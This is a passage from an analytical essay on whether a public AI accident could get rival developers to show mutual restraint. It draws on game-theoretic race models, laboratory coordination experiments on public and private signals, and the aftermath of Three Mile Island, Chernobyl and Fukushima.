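The top row shows Tan's race, and the bottom row shows the formula he derives for a nuclear standoff. He agrees that a larger disaster deters in the standoff, because a side that waits keeps the status quo. He also accepts that a leader would go back to weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. With enough trust, even the effect of believing oneself safer than the rival reverses. At risks of 20% and 25%, for example, a larger D makes a player slower to deploy once p is above 20%.

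In both Tan's and RAND's models, then, the harm from a disaster does not affect the decision of a developer that is sure its rival will race, because one racing player is enough to cause the whole danger. Tan leaves out restrained rivals because, he argues, the race is already under way and a player must take its opponent's acceleration as given. He points out that competition between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of extinction. His model predicts this, but a stag hunt would also produce it if each side expected the other to race.

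An accident can also change numbers other than D. If it raises the probability of disaster from 20% to 60%, Tan's threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, because a misaligned system brings its owner no prize. RAND mentions that accidents might cause a public backlash, which would stall development and reduce the value of being first. If the gap between the prizes halves from 80 to 40 while K stays at 15, θ rises from −0.33 to 0.33, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt even if no one changes their view of the catastrophe.

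In RAND's model, an accident would be most useful if it revealed that a second racing developer adds to the danger, a possibility RAND leaves to future work. Suppose the expected loss from disaster is 40 if one country accelerates and 65 if both do. By holding back, a country facing a racing rival then avoids an expected loss of 25 and gives up 20 in expected prizes, so it holds back whatever the rival does.

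Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each laboratory's speed adds to a hazard they all share. Each laboratory bears only part of the hazard it adds, so the hazard restrains it, but too little. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and a common rule on research spending would stretch that to 69 months. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added, so they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule.

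### If stopping ends the danger

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why such firms don't stop. In their model, two firms develop at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster can wipe out both. Once both have stopped, the risk ends, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

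If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, a publicly known rise in danger can make both stop without mutual trust. Suppose a firm's profits are proportional to the number of years it has spent on development, with a separate reduction for its rival's progress. After t years, further work raises its profits by a fraction 1/t per year. The firm wants to continue while that rate is higher than the annual risk of disaster, so at a risk of 10% both firms stop after ten years. If an accident in the seventh year persuades them that the risk is 20%, their stopping point falls to five years, which they have already passed, so both stop immediately.

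In this model, a firm that stops gives its rival a reason to stop too, so mutual racing is not self-fulfilling. The rival sees that it is now the only source of danger, and that the added risk from its next step would outweigh the gain. The first firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to continue. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting never causes anyone else to wait.

The argument weakens when news of a stop travels slowly, as it might between laboratories that keep their training runs secret. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, so each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If news travels very slowly, they may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also consider that the rival may be a type that never stops. They define *trust* as the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in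 disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

An accident can shift the boundaries of these regions. Suppose that continuing raises a firm's profits by 10% a year, that a rival's continuing lowers them by 5%, and that firms discount the future at 20% a year. An accident raises the perceived risk of disaster from 12% to 20% a year. Comparing the payoffs from stopping, waiting for confirmation and racing gives these levels of trust:

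| Annual risk | Average delay before a stop becomes known | Both stopping at once is an equilibrium if trust is above | Both racing forever is an equilibrium if trust is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5 years | 81% | (at any level) |
| 20% | 5 years | 39% | 74% |
| 12% | 1 year | 92% | 60% |
| 20% | 1 year | 62% | 33% |

With a delay of five years and trust at 50%, stopping together is not an equilibrium before the accident. It becomes one afterward, but racing remains one too, so something still has to lead the firms to choose restraint. If trust is 80% instead, stopping together is still not an equilibrium before the accident, but racing forever is no longer one after it.

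The table also shows why Fudenberg and Koh call faster monitoring double-edged. When the delay falls from five years to one at a risk of 20%, racing forever is an equilibrium only at trust below 33% instead of 74%, since a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and follow. But stopping together requires 62% trust instead of 39%, because a firm loses little by continuing until it sees whether the other has really stopped. At 50% trust and a one-year delay, neither pattern is an equilibrium, and at least one firm will wait for the other to stop first. Governments that responded to an accident only by improving surveillance of AI development could therefore undermine a simultaneous stop that would otherwise have worked, even while making endless racing less likely.

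The accident may change trust as well as the risk. If a developer launches a new system the week after a serious accident, its rival has some reason to think the developer is the type that never stops. Trust could fall from 80% to 30%, which would rule out stopping together if the risk were 20% and the delay five years.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model with low, intermediate and high regions of hazard, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and start again. Systems already built remain risky during a pause until safety research catches up. *Pacing* means tied firms advance no faster than safety research.

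Pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard of racing is at least as large as the profit growth that both firms give up. Suppose joint progress at top speed raises their profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at a fraction g of that speed. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by 20% × (1 − g), which is 8 percentage points a year if g = 0.6. An accident that doubles the perceived hazard from 3% to 6% does not make pacing worthwhile, because both firms still do better by racing together. A rise to 10% makes pacing better for both, though racing may remain an equilibrium too.

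The danger itself removes racing only in the high region. There, a firm that pauses leaves its rival in the lead, but the hazard is high enough that the leader prefers to wait for safety to catch up. As in *Racing to Ruin*, the firm that pauses can rely on its rival's self-interest. An accident could also widen the range in which pacing is possible by speeding up safety research, for instance if governments fund more of it. Yet even safety research that moves almost as fast as AI development would not rule out the racing equilibrium by itself. Secrecy makes pacing harder because the longer firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, the larger the lead they can build before anyone responds.

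These results depend on firms valuing their future profits and losing all of them in a disaster. They also depend on the hazard being high enough to outweigh the gains from the next step. Tan's players may never accept that it is if they regard second place as equivalent to ruin. A state that thinks a rival's AGI would end its sovereignty gains little from a stop that leaves it slightly behind. The assumption that both sides can stop and keep most of what they have built is more plausible for companies, which can go on selling the systems they have.

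### Private evidence about the danger

In the models by RAND, Tan, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, all players know the hazard. An accident can enter these models only as a change in a number that everyone sees, so one public accident has the same effect as two private near misses from which each developer learns the same thing. Players in Baliga and Sjöström's model have private information about their own costs, and states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model have private information about their capabilities, but they learn nothing from it about a danger they share.

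*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories that each have a private system for warning of catastrophic risk. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model produces a *hysteresis trap*, in which the laboratories fear losing their place in the race and so require too high a level of risk before they act. As a result, they fail to act together even when a warning is compelling.

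Sharing the warning may not help, because the rival may doubt it, just as it may doubt a reported near miss. A laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence deepens the doubt and damages trust in its later disclosures. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is itself nearly able to verify the evidence. Verification is easier after a visible accident than after a private near miss.

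Nobody appears to have published a global game in which developers have private signals about a shared danger and an AI accident is the public event that changes what they expect of each other. The *publicity multiplier* of about 3 in the earlier example therefore comes from general coordination theory, not from a model of the AI race. Anyone building such a model would have to choose between assumptions on which the existing models differ, most importantly whether a developer that restrains itself unilaterally reduces the danger. If it does not, as in RAND's and Tan's models, θ stays below 1 and no public signal can rule out mutual racing. A sufficiently alarming accident can rule it out if unilateral restraint does reduce the danger, either because each racing developer adds to the danger or because a rival who sees the restraint will follow.

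## What coordination experiments show about public and private signals

In the theory of global games, a public accident influences developers partly by changing what they expect each other to do. The size of this strategic effect depends on how people reason about one another, which economists have studied in laboratory games. Most players are students playing for modest sums, and their instructions mention numbers and payoffs but not AI. In a typical game, they choose between a safe option, which corresponds to racing, and a risky one, which corresponds to restraint and pays only if others choose it too.

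### Groups of fifteen

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared private with public information in a game based on speculative attacks on a currency. Heinemann's slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, describe 29 sessions of 15 students each, held in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In a standard session, each student chose between options A and B 160 times. Option A paid a fixed 20 or 50 points. Option B paid Y points if enough of the 15 students chose it, and nothing otherwise.

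Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer players B needed. In most sessions, B needed ten players at Y = 40 but only five at Y = 60. A higher Y makes the risky option both more rewarding and less dependent on others, so Y works like the danger level in a race. Everyone saw Y in sessions with common information, while each player in sessions with private information saw a different number within 10 points of it.

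In theory, private information should lead every group to the same cutoff, while common information makes any cutoff between the fixed payment and about 75 self-fulfilling. The groups' average cutoffs were:

| Fixed payment | Players that B needs | Predicted cutoff, private information | Observed, private information | Observed, common information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | more | 42 | 42 | 38 |
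| 20 | fewer | 32 | 30 | 27 |
| 50 | more | 66 | 54 | 53 |
| 50 | fewer | 61 | 55 | 53 |

Players took the risk at slightly lower values of Y when everyone could see it. After allowing for other differences between sessions, Heinemann estimates the gap at 3.6 points, enough to change the choice in 4.5% of cases. Cutoffs varied about as much between sessions in the groups with common information as in the other groups, so common information did not scatter groups across the possible equilibria. If developers behave like these students, the outcome may be more predictable than the theory implies after an accident that reveals the danger very precisely.

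Players with common information behaved as if each of the others had a 60% to 70% chance of choosing B. Two developers with that much confidence in each other would choose restraint once θ passed a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4, below the 0.5 at which restraint becomes risk-dominant.

In two further sessions, one with common information and one with private information, a few of the choices paid a euro per point, several hundred times the usual rate. With a fixed payment of 20, the cutoff was about 47 under common information, compared with 38 at the usual rate, and about 56 under private information, compared with 42. Heinemann attributes this to risk aversion. Two sessions are limited evidence, but they suggest that players need more reason to rely on others when they have a lot to lose, and developers have far more to lose than these students did.

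Earlier success also affected the cutoffs. In an early version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) report that when the fixed payment was 20, groups chose cutoffs about 5 points lower if they had first played with a payment of 50. In that first game, B was worth choosing only at high values of Y, where few players had to choose it for it to succeed, so groups coordinated easily. One explanation Heinemann and colleagues offer is that this success made players trust the group more. Rival developers that had already taken a small precaution together might likewise find it easier to agree on a costly one after an accident.

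An accident would add a public signal to the private ones developers already have. Neither kind of session combines the two, but a 2006 follow-up by Cornand did. *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) reports that players with both signals relied more on the public one.

### Two players at a time

Two rival developers may find it easier to coordinate than fifteen would. Heinemann and colleagues describe experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which pairs reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after they had coordinated well in other games.

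Cabrales and colleagues tested a two-player global game. Restraint paid 80 points if both players chose it and nothing to a player who chose it alone. Racing paid X whatever the other player did, with X equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. In the notation of the race, the cost of lone restraint is 80 points and θ = (80 − X)/80, which is at most 0.375. Racing is therefore always risk-dominant, and restraint is never the better choice against a rival that races. Deleting dominated choices leaves racing as the only outcome if players have only private signals about X, but mutual restraint is also an equilibrium if both know X and it is below 80.

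A second game had the same five values of θ, but lone restraint cost only 32 points. In all, 176 students played in groups of eight for 50 rounds, with a new random partner from the group in each round. Averaged over all the rounds, they chose restraint this often when θ was 0.375 or their private signal pointed to the highest danger:

| Cost of lone restraint | Both players know the payoffs | Private signals |
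|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 62% | 33% |
| 32 points | 71% | 73% |

In the first game, private signals eventually led to racing, as the theory predicts. By the last rounds, players with the most alarming signal chose restraint only 12% of the time. Common knowledge of the payoffs sustained restraint at this danger level in most groups. Only two of the ten groups across the two games settled on racing, and the other eight chose restraint 77% of the time.

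In the second game, the kind of information made no clear difference. Of the eight groups with private signals, four ended up racing, two restraining and two in between. The theory predicts the same behaviour in both games because θ is the same, but players learned more slowly to avoid restraint when they lost less by choosing it alone. An estimate of θ may therefore not be enough to predict what developers will do, because how much they stand to lose in absolute terms may also matter.

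The effect of information in the first game took about 30 rounds to appear. In the first five rounds, players restrained about equally often with either kind of information, though there were too few groups to rule out a moderate difference. Nothing in the players' comments suggested that they had worked through the chain of dominated choices. They seem to have given up on restraint after choosing it alone and earning nothing. Developers will not get 30 chances to respond to the same kind of accident, so they may behave more like players in the early rounds.

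In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied the precision of private signals. Players in pairs either knew the state exactly or saw it with an error whose standard deviation was 1, 10 or 20. As signals became more precise, the cutoff above which players took the risky action moved towards the efficient one, above which both players gain by taking the risk together. In theory, it should approach the risk-dominant cutoff, where the reward for joint action is twice its cost. More precise signals therefore led to more cooperation than the theory predicts.

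Szkup and Trevino then asked players what they believed. The players' estimates of the state were accurate on average, but those with precise signals overestimated how willing their partner was to take the risk, and those with noisy signals underestimated it. In a related experiment, reported in *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let players choose how precise their signals would be. Those who chose more precise signals set lower cutoffs than predicted, and those who chose less precise ones set higher cutoffs.

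If people respond to public evidence in the same way, a well-documented accident could make developers more confident in each other, while an equally alarming but confusing one could make them pessimistic. This is a guess, because both experiments used only private signals.

### How far people reason about a public signal

*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) provides the clearest measurement of the extra weight people give to public evidence. It uses Morris and Shin's game, in which each player tries to match both the true state and the other player's choice, with a weight of r on matching the other player. The 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg, played in pairs. Each saw one private signal and one public signal of equal accuracy, so a player who cared only about matching the true state would give each signal a weight of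 50%.

The table compares the observed weights in the main sessions with two predictions. The first is the equilibrium, in which players reason about each other without limit. The second is for a player who takes only two steps of reasoning. This player assumes that the other player weights both signals equally, and the best reply is to put a weight of 1/2 + r/4 on the public signal.

| Weight on matching (r) | Equilibrium weight on the public signal | Weight after two steps | Observed weight |
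|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 56% | 51–52% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 63% | 56–59% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 67%, rising to 77% |

Players gave the public signal extra weight, but less than they would in equilibrium, and the gap did not close with practice when r was 0.25 or 0.5. At r = 0.25, they gave it almost the same weight as players with no reason to match each other. In later sessions at r = 0.5, where players had until then practised pure matching with only one of the two signals, the weight on the public signal was only 52–54%. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that two steps of reasoning describe the players better than equilibrium does. Players also underestimated how much they could learn from the public signal about the other player's beliefs, which explains part of the gap.

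In the earlier example of a public accident, stopping after two steps of reasoning would cut the publicity multiplier from about 3 to about 1.7. Developers with specialist staff may reason further than students do, but each must also believe that its rival will.

Limited reasoning also weakens the case that public information can do harm. Cornand and Heinemann show that if players stop after two steps of reasoning, more precise public information always helps in Morris and Shin's model. But more precise private information can make a group worse off if the group benefits when its members match each other's actions.

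When coordination is the only aim, even a modest response to a public signal can raise payoffs substantially. In some sessions, players earned 100 points minus the squared distance between their two choices. They averaged 10 points with private signals alone and 88 when the same groups later played with a public signal as well, although part of the gain may have come from practice.

Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) found in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* that players reacted less to public disclosures than theory predicts, partly because they reasoned only a few steps and partly because they paid too little attention. An accident that leads the news is harder to overlook than an incident report, so inattention may be less of a problem for such accidents.

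### Messages with no information in them

Even an event that reveals nothing about the danger could become a focal point for developers. Economists call such an event a *sunspot*. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, ran markets with a high-price and a low-price equilibrium and announced a random "forecast" of one or the other. Traders sometimes learned to follow the forecasts, depending on how the market was organised and whether the wording had an obvious meaning. If this holds for developers, an event works better as a focal point when everyone can see which action it favours. Developers would tend to read an accident as a reason for caution, but they could also read it as a sign that a rival is further ahead than they thought.

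People sometimes follow a random message even when theory predicts that they will ignore it. In *Sunspots in Global Games* (Heinemann and Moradi, 2018), players could buy a message that read either "Choose A" or "Choose B", and everyone knew that the computer picked it at random. When private signals about the payoffs are precise enough, the game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody buys the message. Most groups learned to ignore it, but in about a third, following the message eventually became the most common choice for some intermediate range of signals.

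Players expected about twice as many others to follow the message as actually did. They also followed it over a wider range of signals when their private signals were noisier. A developer that is unsure about the danger may therefore respond to an accident that it considers uninformative, because it overestimates how strongly its rival will respond.

The message does not have to be public to affect behaviour either. Heinemann and Moradi report that *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2011) found that irrelevant messages can influence players who do not all see the same one, even when following them is not an equilibrium. Cornand and Heinemann cite an experiment by Fehr and others in which irrelevant private messages made players worse off in a pure coordination game. After an accident, rumours that reach each company separately could also leave the companies worse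 off.

These players' only stake was in matching each other, and a random message was often their only hint. Developers have many other hints, including each other's hiring, spending and public statements. The experiments make it plausible that a focal point could form after an accident, but they do not show which of many competing events developers would follow.

### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

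After an accident, developers may agree that a disaster is possible without knowing how much restraint would prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem in groups of ten players who could each pay into a common fund to avert a shared loss. When players knew the required amount, most groups raised it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the required amount could lie anywhere in a wide range, groups almost always fell short. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range, and cooperation recovered only when little uncertainty remained.

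A simplified example shows why uncertainty about the amount needed has a different effect from uncertainty about the loss. Suppose a disaster costs each of ten players €30, and the fund needs €150 to prevent it. If the other nine have paid €15 each, the last player can pay €15 to save €30, so everyone paying a fair share is an equilibrium. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from €100 to €200. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €3 to the group but only 30 cents to the player who pays it, so the coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If players were unsure only about the loss, which was equally likely to be €20 or €40, the last player would still pay €15 to save €30 on average.

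An accident can therefore fail to produce restraint if it persuades developers that a loss of control would be terrible but leaves them unsure how far they have to slow down. It would do more to encourage restraint if it revealed a boundary, such as the capability level above which agents escape standard test environments.

The problem may be less severe with two large rivals than with ten small players. If only two players shared the same total loss of €300, each extra euro would save the player who paid it €1.50. Each would want to keep paying, as long as the other paid enough to bring the fund into the range where extra money helps.

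### People and language models in an AI race

Two recent experiments put players in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online took the role of companies and competed in pairs. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often it had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to lose all its earnings, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

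The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

The better-known results come from exploratory analysis. The most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. When a player had just played safe and the race was level, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose unsafely next by about 80%.

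The effect of falling behind is less certain than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with odds of an unsafe choice about a third higher. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated odds were slightly lower with each step behind. The study reports these results only as associations, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

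The experiment is still useful because it shows that people copy a rival's unsafe choices, which suggests that visible racing after an accident could undo the accident's effect. But it cannot show how players respond to an accident. Players knew the maximum risk from the start and could follow how each company's risk built up, so they had nothing to learn about the danger. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it. The game also had no private evidence about a shared danger and no public event that could change what players expected of each other.

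In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same race to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the codes it used to answer, could change its later choices even though the rules stayed the same.

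Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development also responded differently to their rivals' choices and to being ahead or behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and do not treat the models as replacements for human participants. Simulated races between language models are inexpensive to run, but they cannot yet reliably predict how companies or governments would respond to an accident.

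### An experiment with an accident in it

A direct test would combine the AI race with a global game. Two players would choose between restraint and racing, with payoffs that depend on a hidden danger level θ. Each would get a private signal, and both would see a fairly reassuring public one. Some pairs would learn nothing more. In other pairs, each player would privately learn of a near miss without knowing whether the other had one too. The remaining pairs would learn of an accident together and be told that both players had seen it.

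The near misses and the accident would have to raise a player's own estimate of the danger by the same amount, so that any difference in behaviour came from what players expected of each other. The experimenter could check this by paying players for accurate predictions of the danger and of the rival's choice.

With the numbers from the earlier example and a danger level of 0.6, both players should restrain in 45% of pairs after two private near misses and in 85% after a public accident. About 20 pairs per treatment would be enough to detect this difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. If players reason only two steps ahead, however, the rate after a public accident falls to 60%. Detecting that smaller effect would take roughly 150 pairs per treatment, so a small study that found no effect would be only weak evidence against one.

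Other treatments could test the weak points of the theory. In one, each player would have a 10% chance of missing the accident, which should remove part of the strategic effect. Another would replace the accident with a dramatic event that both players knew was uninformative, to see whether it worked as a focal point. A third would keep θ below 1, so that restraint was never the better choice against a rival that raced. If a very alarming accident still ended the racing, the deletion of dominated choices could not explain it.

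Players should also face the same rival throughout. Students in these experiments usually change partners after every round, which two leading developers cannot do. Some of the players should be teams, because a company or government has to agree internally on what an accident means before it can predict how its rival will interpret it.

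## What past accidents and near-catastrophes changed between rivals

Players in coordination experiments risk small sums against strangers. Past accidents show what real rivals did with far more at stake, but there is no control group. Nobody can observe what other governments would have done if only the Soviet government had known about Chernobyl. After an accident, rivals may restrain themselves because each now expects the others to. They may also do so because a new law requires it, because carelessness has become more expensive or care cheaper, or because an existing organisation had a plan ready. The theory of global games is about the first of these causes, so a case supports it only to the extent that the others don't explain what the rivals did.

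Five famous cases look like this when one asks the same questions of each:

| Event | Who saw it, and did rivals know the others had? | Did beliefs about the danger change? | What did rivals do together? | What else was at work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Every US utility, and each knew it | Yes, including the danger to the industry | US utilities founded a joint inspection body | Insurance, shared liability, stricter federal rules |
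| Chernobyl, 1986 | Only the Soviet side for two days, then all of Europe | Yes | Two treaties on warnings and aid, later a world association of operators | Existing guidelines and an agency able to draft treaties, Soviet openness |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Everyone | Yes, but governments drew different conclusions | A voluntary action plan | Treaties from 1986 already in force, national control of safety |
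| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Both governments, though not every near miss | Probably | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests | Earlier test-ban talks, worry about fallout |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Scientists and governments worldwide | Yes | A treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible | Substitutes, trade sanctions, a UN framework |

### Utilities that one accident could ruin

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The release of radiation was negligible. Even so, about 140,000 people left the area, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the following years, according to a post on the AI policy blog The Option Space.

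Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had less to gain from getting ahead of each other than AI developers do. They also had little to do with each other before the accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes each one as an "island unto itself". The accident showed them that they shared a reputation. Later that year Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said in a speech titled *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that nuclear power was on trial, "probably for its life". Rees's title refers to the fact that any utility could lose its business through another's carelessness.

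Utilities are not necessarily careful just because an accident at one hurts them all. Suppose there are 26 utilities, and one serious accident anywhere costs each of them the same amount. Over some period, a careless utility has a 4% chance of causing an accident and a careful one has a 1% chance, and being careful costs a utility $15 million. A utility's care saves it money only if none of the other 25 has an accident. The chance of that is 78% if they are all careful (0.99²⁵) but only 36% if they are all careless (0.96²⁵).

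| Loss to each utility from one accident | What care saves if the others are careful | What care saves if the others are careless | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $12 million | $5 million | all careless |
| $1 billion | $23 million | $11 million | all careless, or all careful |
| $1.5 billion | $35 million | $16 million | all careful |

Care is a strategic complement here, meaning that each utility has more reason to be careful when the others are. An accident that raises everyone's estimate of the loss moves the industry to a lower row of the table. In the middle row, each utility still needs some assurance that the others are being careful.

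After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. A committee of utility executives was already planning the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened that December. Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how it works. Teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site every two years. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them the grade of every site. A chief executive whose plant gets the second-worst grade has to explain it at the meeting.

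This meeting gives the utilities a public signal about each other's conduct. Every chief executive learns how careful the others are, and sees the others learn it too. People outside the industry do not hear the grades, so a signal can be public among rivals only.

Payoffs also changed with the creation of INPO. In 1979, Selby already expected that utilities would have to join to get insurance. The industry's own insurer came to charge less for sites with top grades, and the National Commission thought the insurer would soon consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO. In the middle row of the table, a $5 million difference in premiums would be enough to make care the better choice even if all the other utilities were careless. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, gives most weight to the Price-Anderson Act, a liability law from before the accident under which US nuclear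 plants in effect insured one another. If he is right, the utilities already had a common interest, and the accident made them notice it.

INPO had little power at first. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Several top executives lost their jobs only in 1988, after federal regulators had ordered a shutdown and an INPO panel had condemned the plan for restarting the plant. The National Commission credits INPO with part of the industry's later safety record, though federal regulators had also become stricter. The commission also reports a complaint by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that an inspector paid by the industry has a conflict of interest.

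Three Mile Island is good evidence that companies can respond to a visible accident with joint precautions that no law requires. It is harder to say how much of this came from changed expectations, because insurance gave companies another reason to take those precautions. Insurance and the yearly meeting may also explain why the arrangement lasted. By contrast, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, oil companies promised to pay for research on cleaning up spills, but the National Commission found that they forgot those commitments as memories of the spill faded.

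New companies do not automatically join an industry's safety arrangements. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors had joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' scheme for reactor suppliers. An accident at a new company's reactor could hurt the established utilities as much as an accident at one of their own.

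### A hidden accident and a treaty about warnings

The Chernobyl accident was at first a private signal, because the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours when a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. Radiation had spread over much of Europe by the time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received official notice, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). Every government could now measure the fallout and knew that its neighbours were measuring it too.

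The IAEA's board decided on 21 May to have two treaties drafted. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states, including both superpowers, met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus. The agency's members adopted them in September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. According to OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, the Convention on Early Notification came into force on 27 October and now has 136 parties.

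That convention requires a state to report an accident without delay if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The second convention deals with emergency aid. GAO points out that neither covers accident prevention. Some governments worried that a state could still delay its warning, much as the Soviet Union had. Most of the states with nuclear weapons did not want to be required to disclose minor accidents involving those weapons, and the first convention lets each state choose whether to report accidents outside its scope.

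The states therefore promised to make future private signals public. This matters for an AI race, where near misses can stay secret. But a government loses little except prestige by warning its neighbours of a radioactive cloud, even if they would not have warned it. How quickly the states agreed to the treaty is therefore weak evidence that an accident can overcome the fear of being exploited for showing restraint alone.

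Preparation explains much of the speed. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and the experts could start from working drafts, which the IAEA later reprinted with the conventions. The Option Space argues that the negotiations would probably have taken years without an agency that both blocs belonged to and trusted. It compares them with the Mine Ban Treaty, which took 14 months even with a deliberately fast procedure. But states had not made the guidelines binding before Chernobyl. According to the IAEA record, the Hungarian delegate at the session that adopted the conventions regretted that states had needed a major accident to reach even preliminary agreement.

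The accident was not enough to make states accept restrictions on how they ran their reactors. Some IAEA members proposed mandatory safety standards and inspections, but many others, including the United States, objected that these would infringe national sovereignty and cost a lot for doubtful benefit.

Plant operators acted later than governments, but their agreement was closer to mutual restraint. In May 1989, nearly all of the 150 authorities that ran nuclear plants, from 31 countries, met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), organisers told the Los Angeles Times. WANO's *Our history* gives the same reason that US utilities had given ten years earlier, that an event at one plant affects every plant. WANO members evaluate each other's plants and share performance data.

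No treaty obliged them to do this, and they came from both sides of the Cold War, so WANO fits the idea of changed expectations better than the two conventions do. But three years had passed since the accident, and the Soviet government had become more open. The founders also had a model in INPO, which was created after Three Mile Island, although that accident produced no treaty. Many of WANO's programmes followed INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

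### Fukushima was as visible as Chernobyl

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Reactor fuel melted, and 80,000 people had to leave their homes. The accident has the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. Other countries did not have to discover it through their own radiation detectors, as they had with Chernobyl.

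Six months later, all 151 member states of the IAEA approved an action plan of voluntary measures. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reports that Germany, France, Switzerland, Canada and others wanted stricter measures, while the United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed any move towards mandatory outside inspections. The IAEA had weakened its proposals over three drafts, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). The final plan let outside experts check a plant only if its government asked them to, and the German envoy called the result regrettable, DW reported.

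One explanation is that governments drew different conclusions from the same accident. Germany passed a law to close all its reactors by 2022, while other countries responded by checking whether their own plants could withstand floods and earthquakes. Each government also knew that the others disagreed, so common knowledge of the accident did not produce common knowledge of the right response.

But the responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima differed less than they seem to. The United States opposed mandatory inspections after both accidents, and neither the 1986 conventions nor the 2011 plan imposed them. In 1986, states lacked a rule about warnings and could agree on one because it demanded little of them. By 2011 that rule had been in force for 25 years, and the remaining step was mandatory inspections, which states had already refused.

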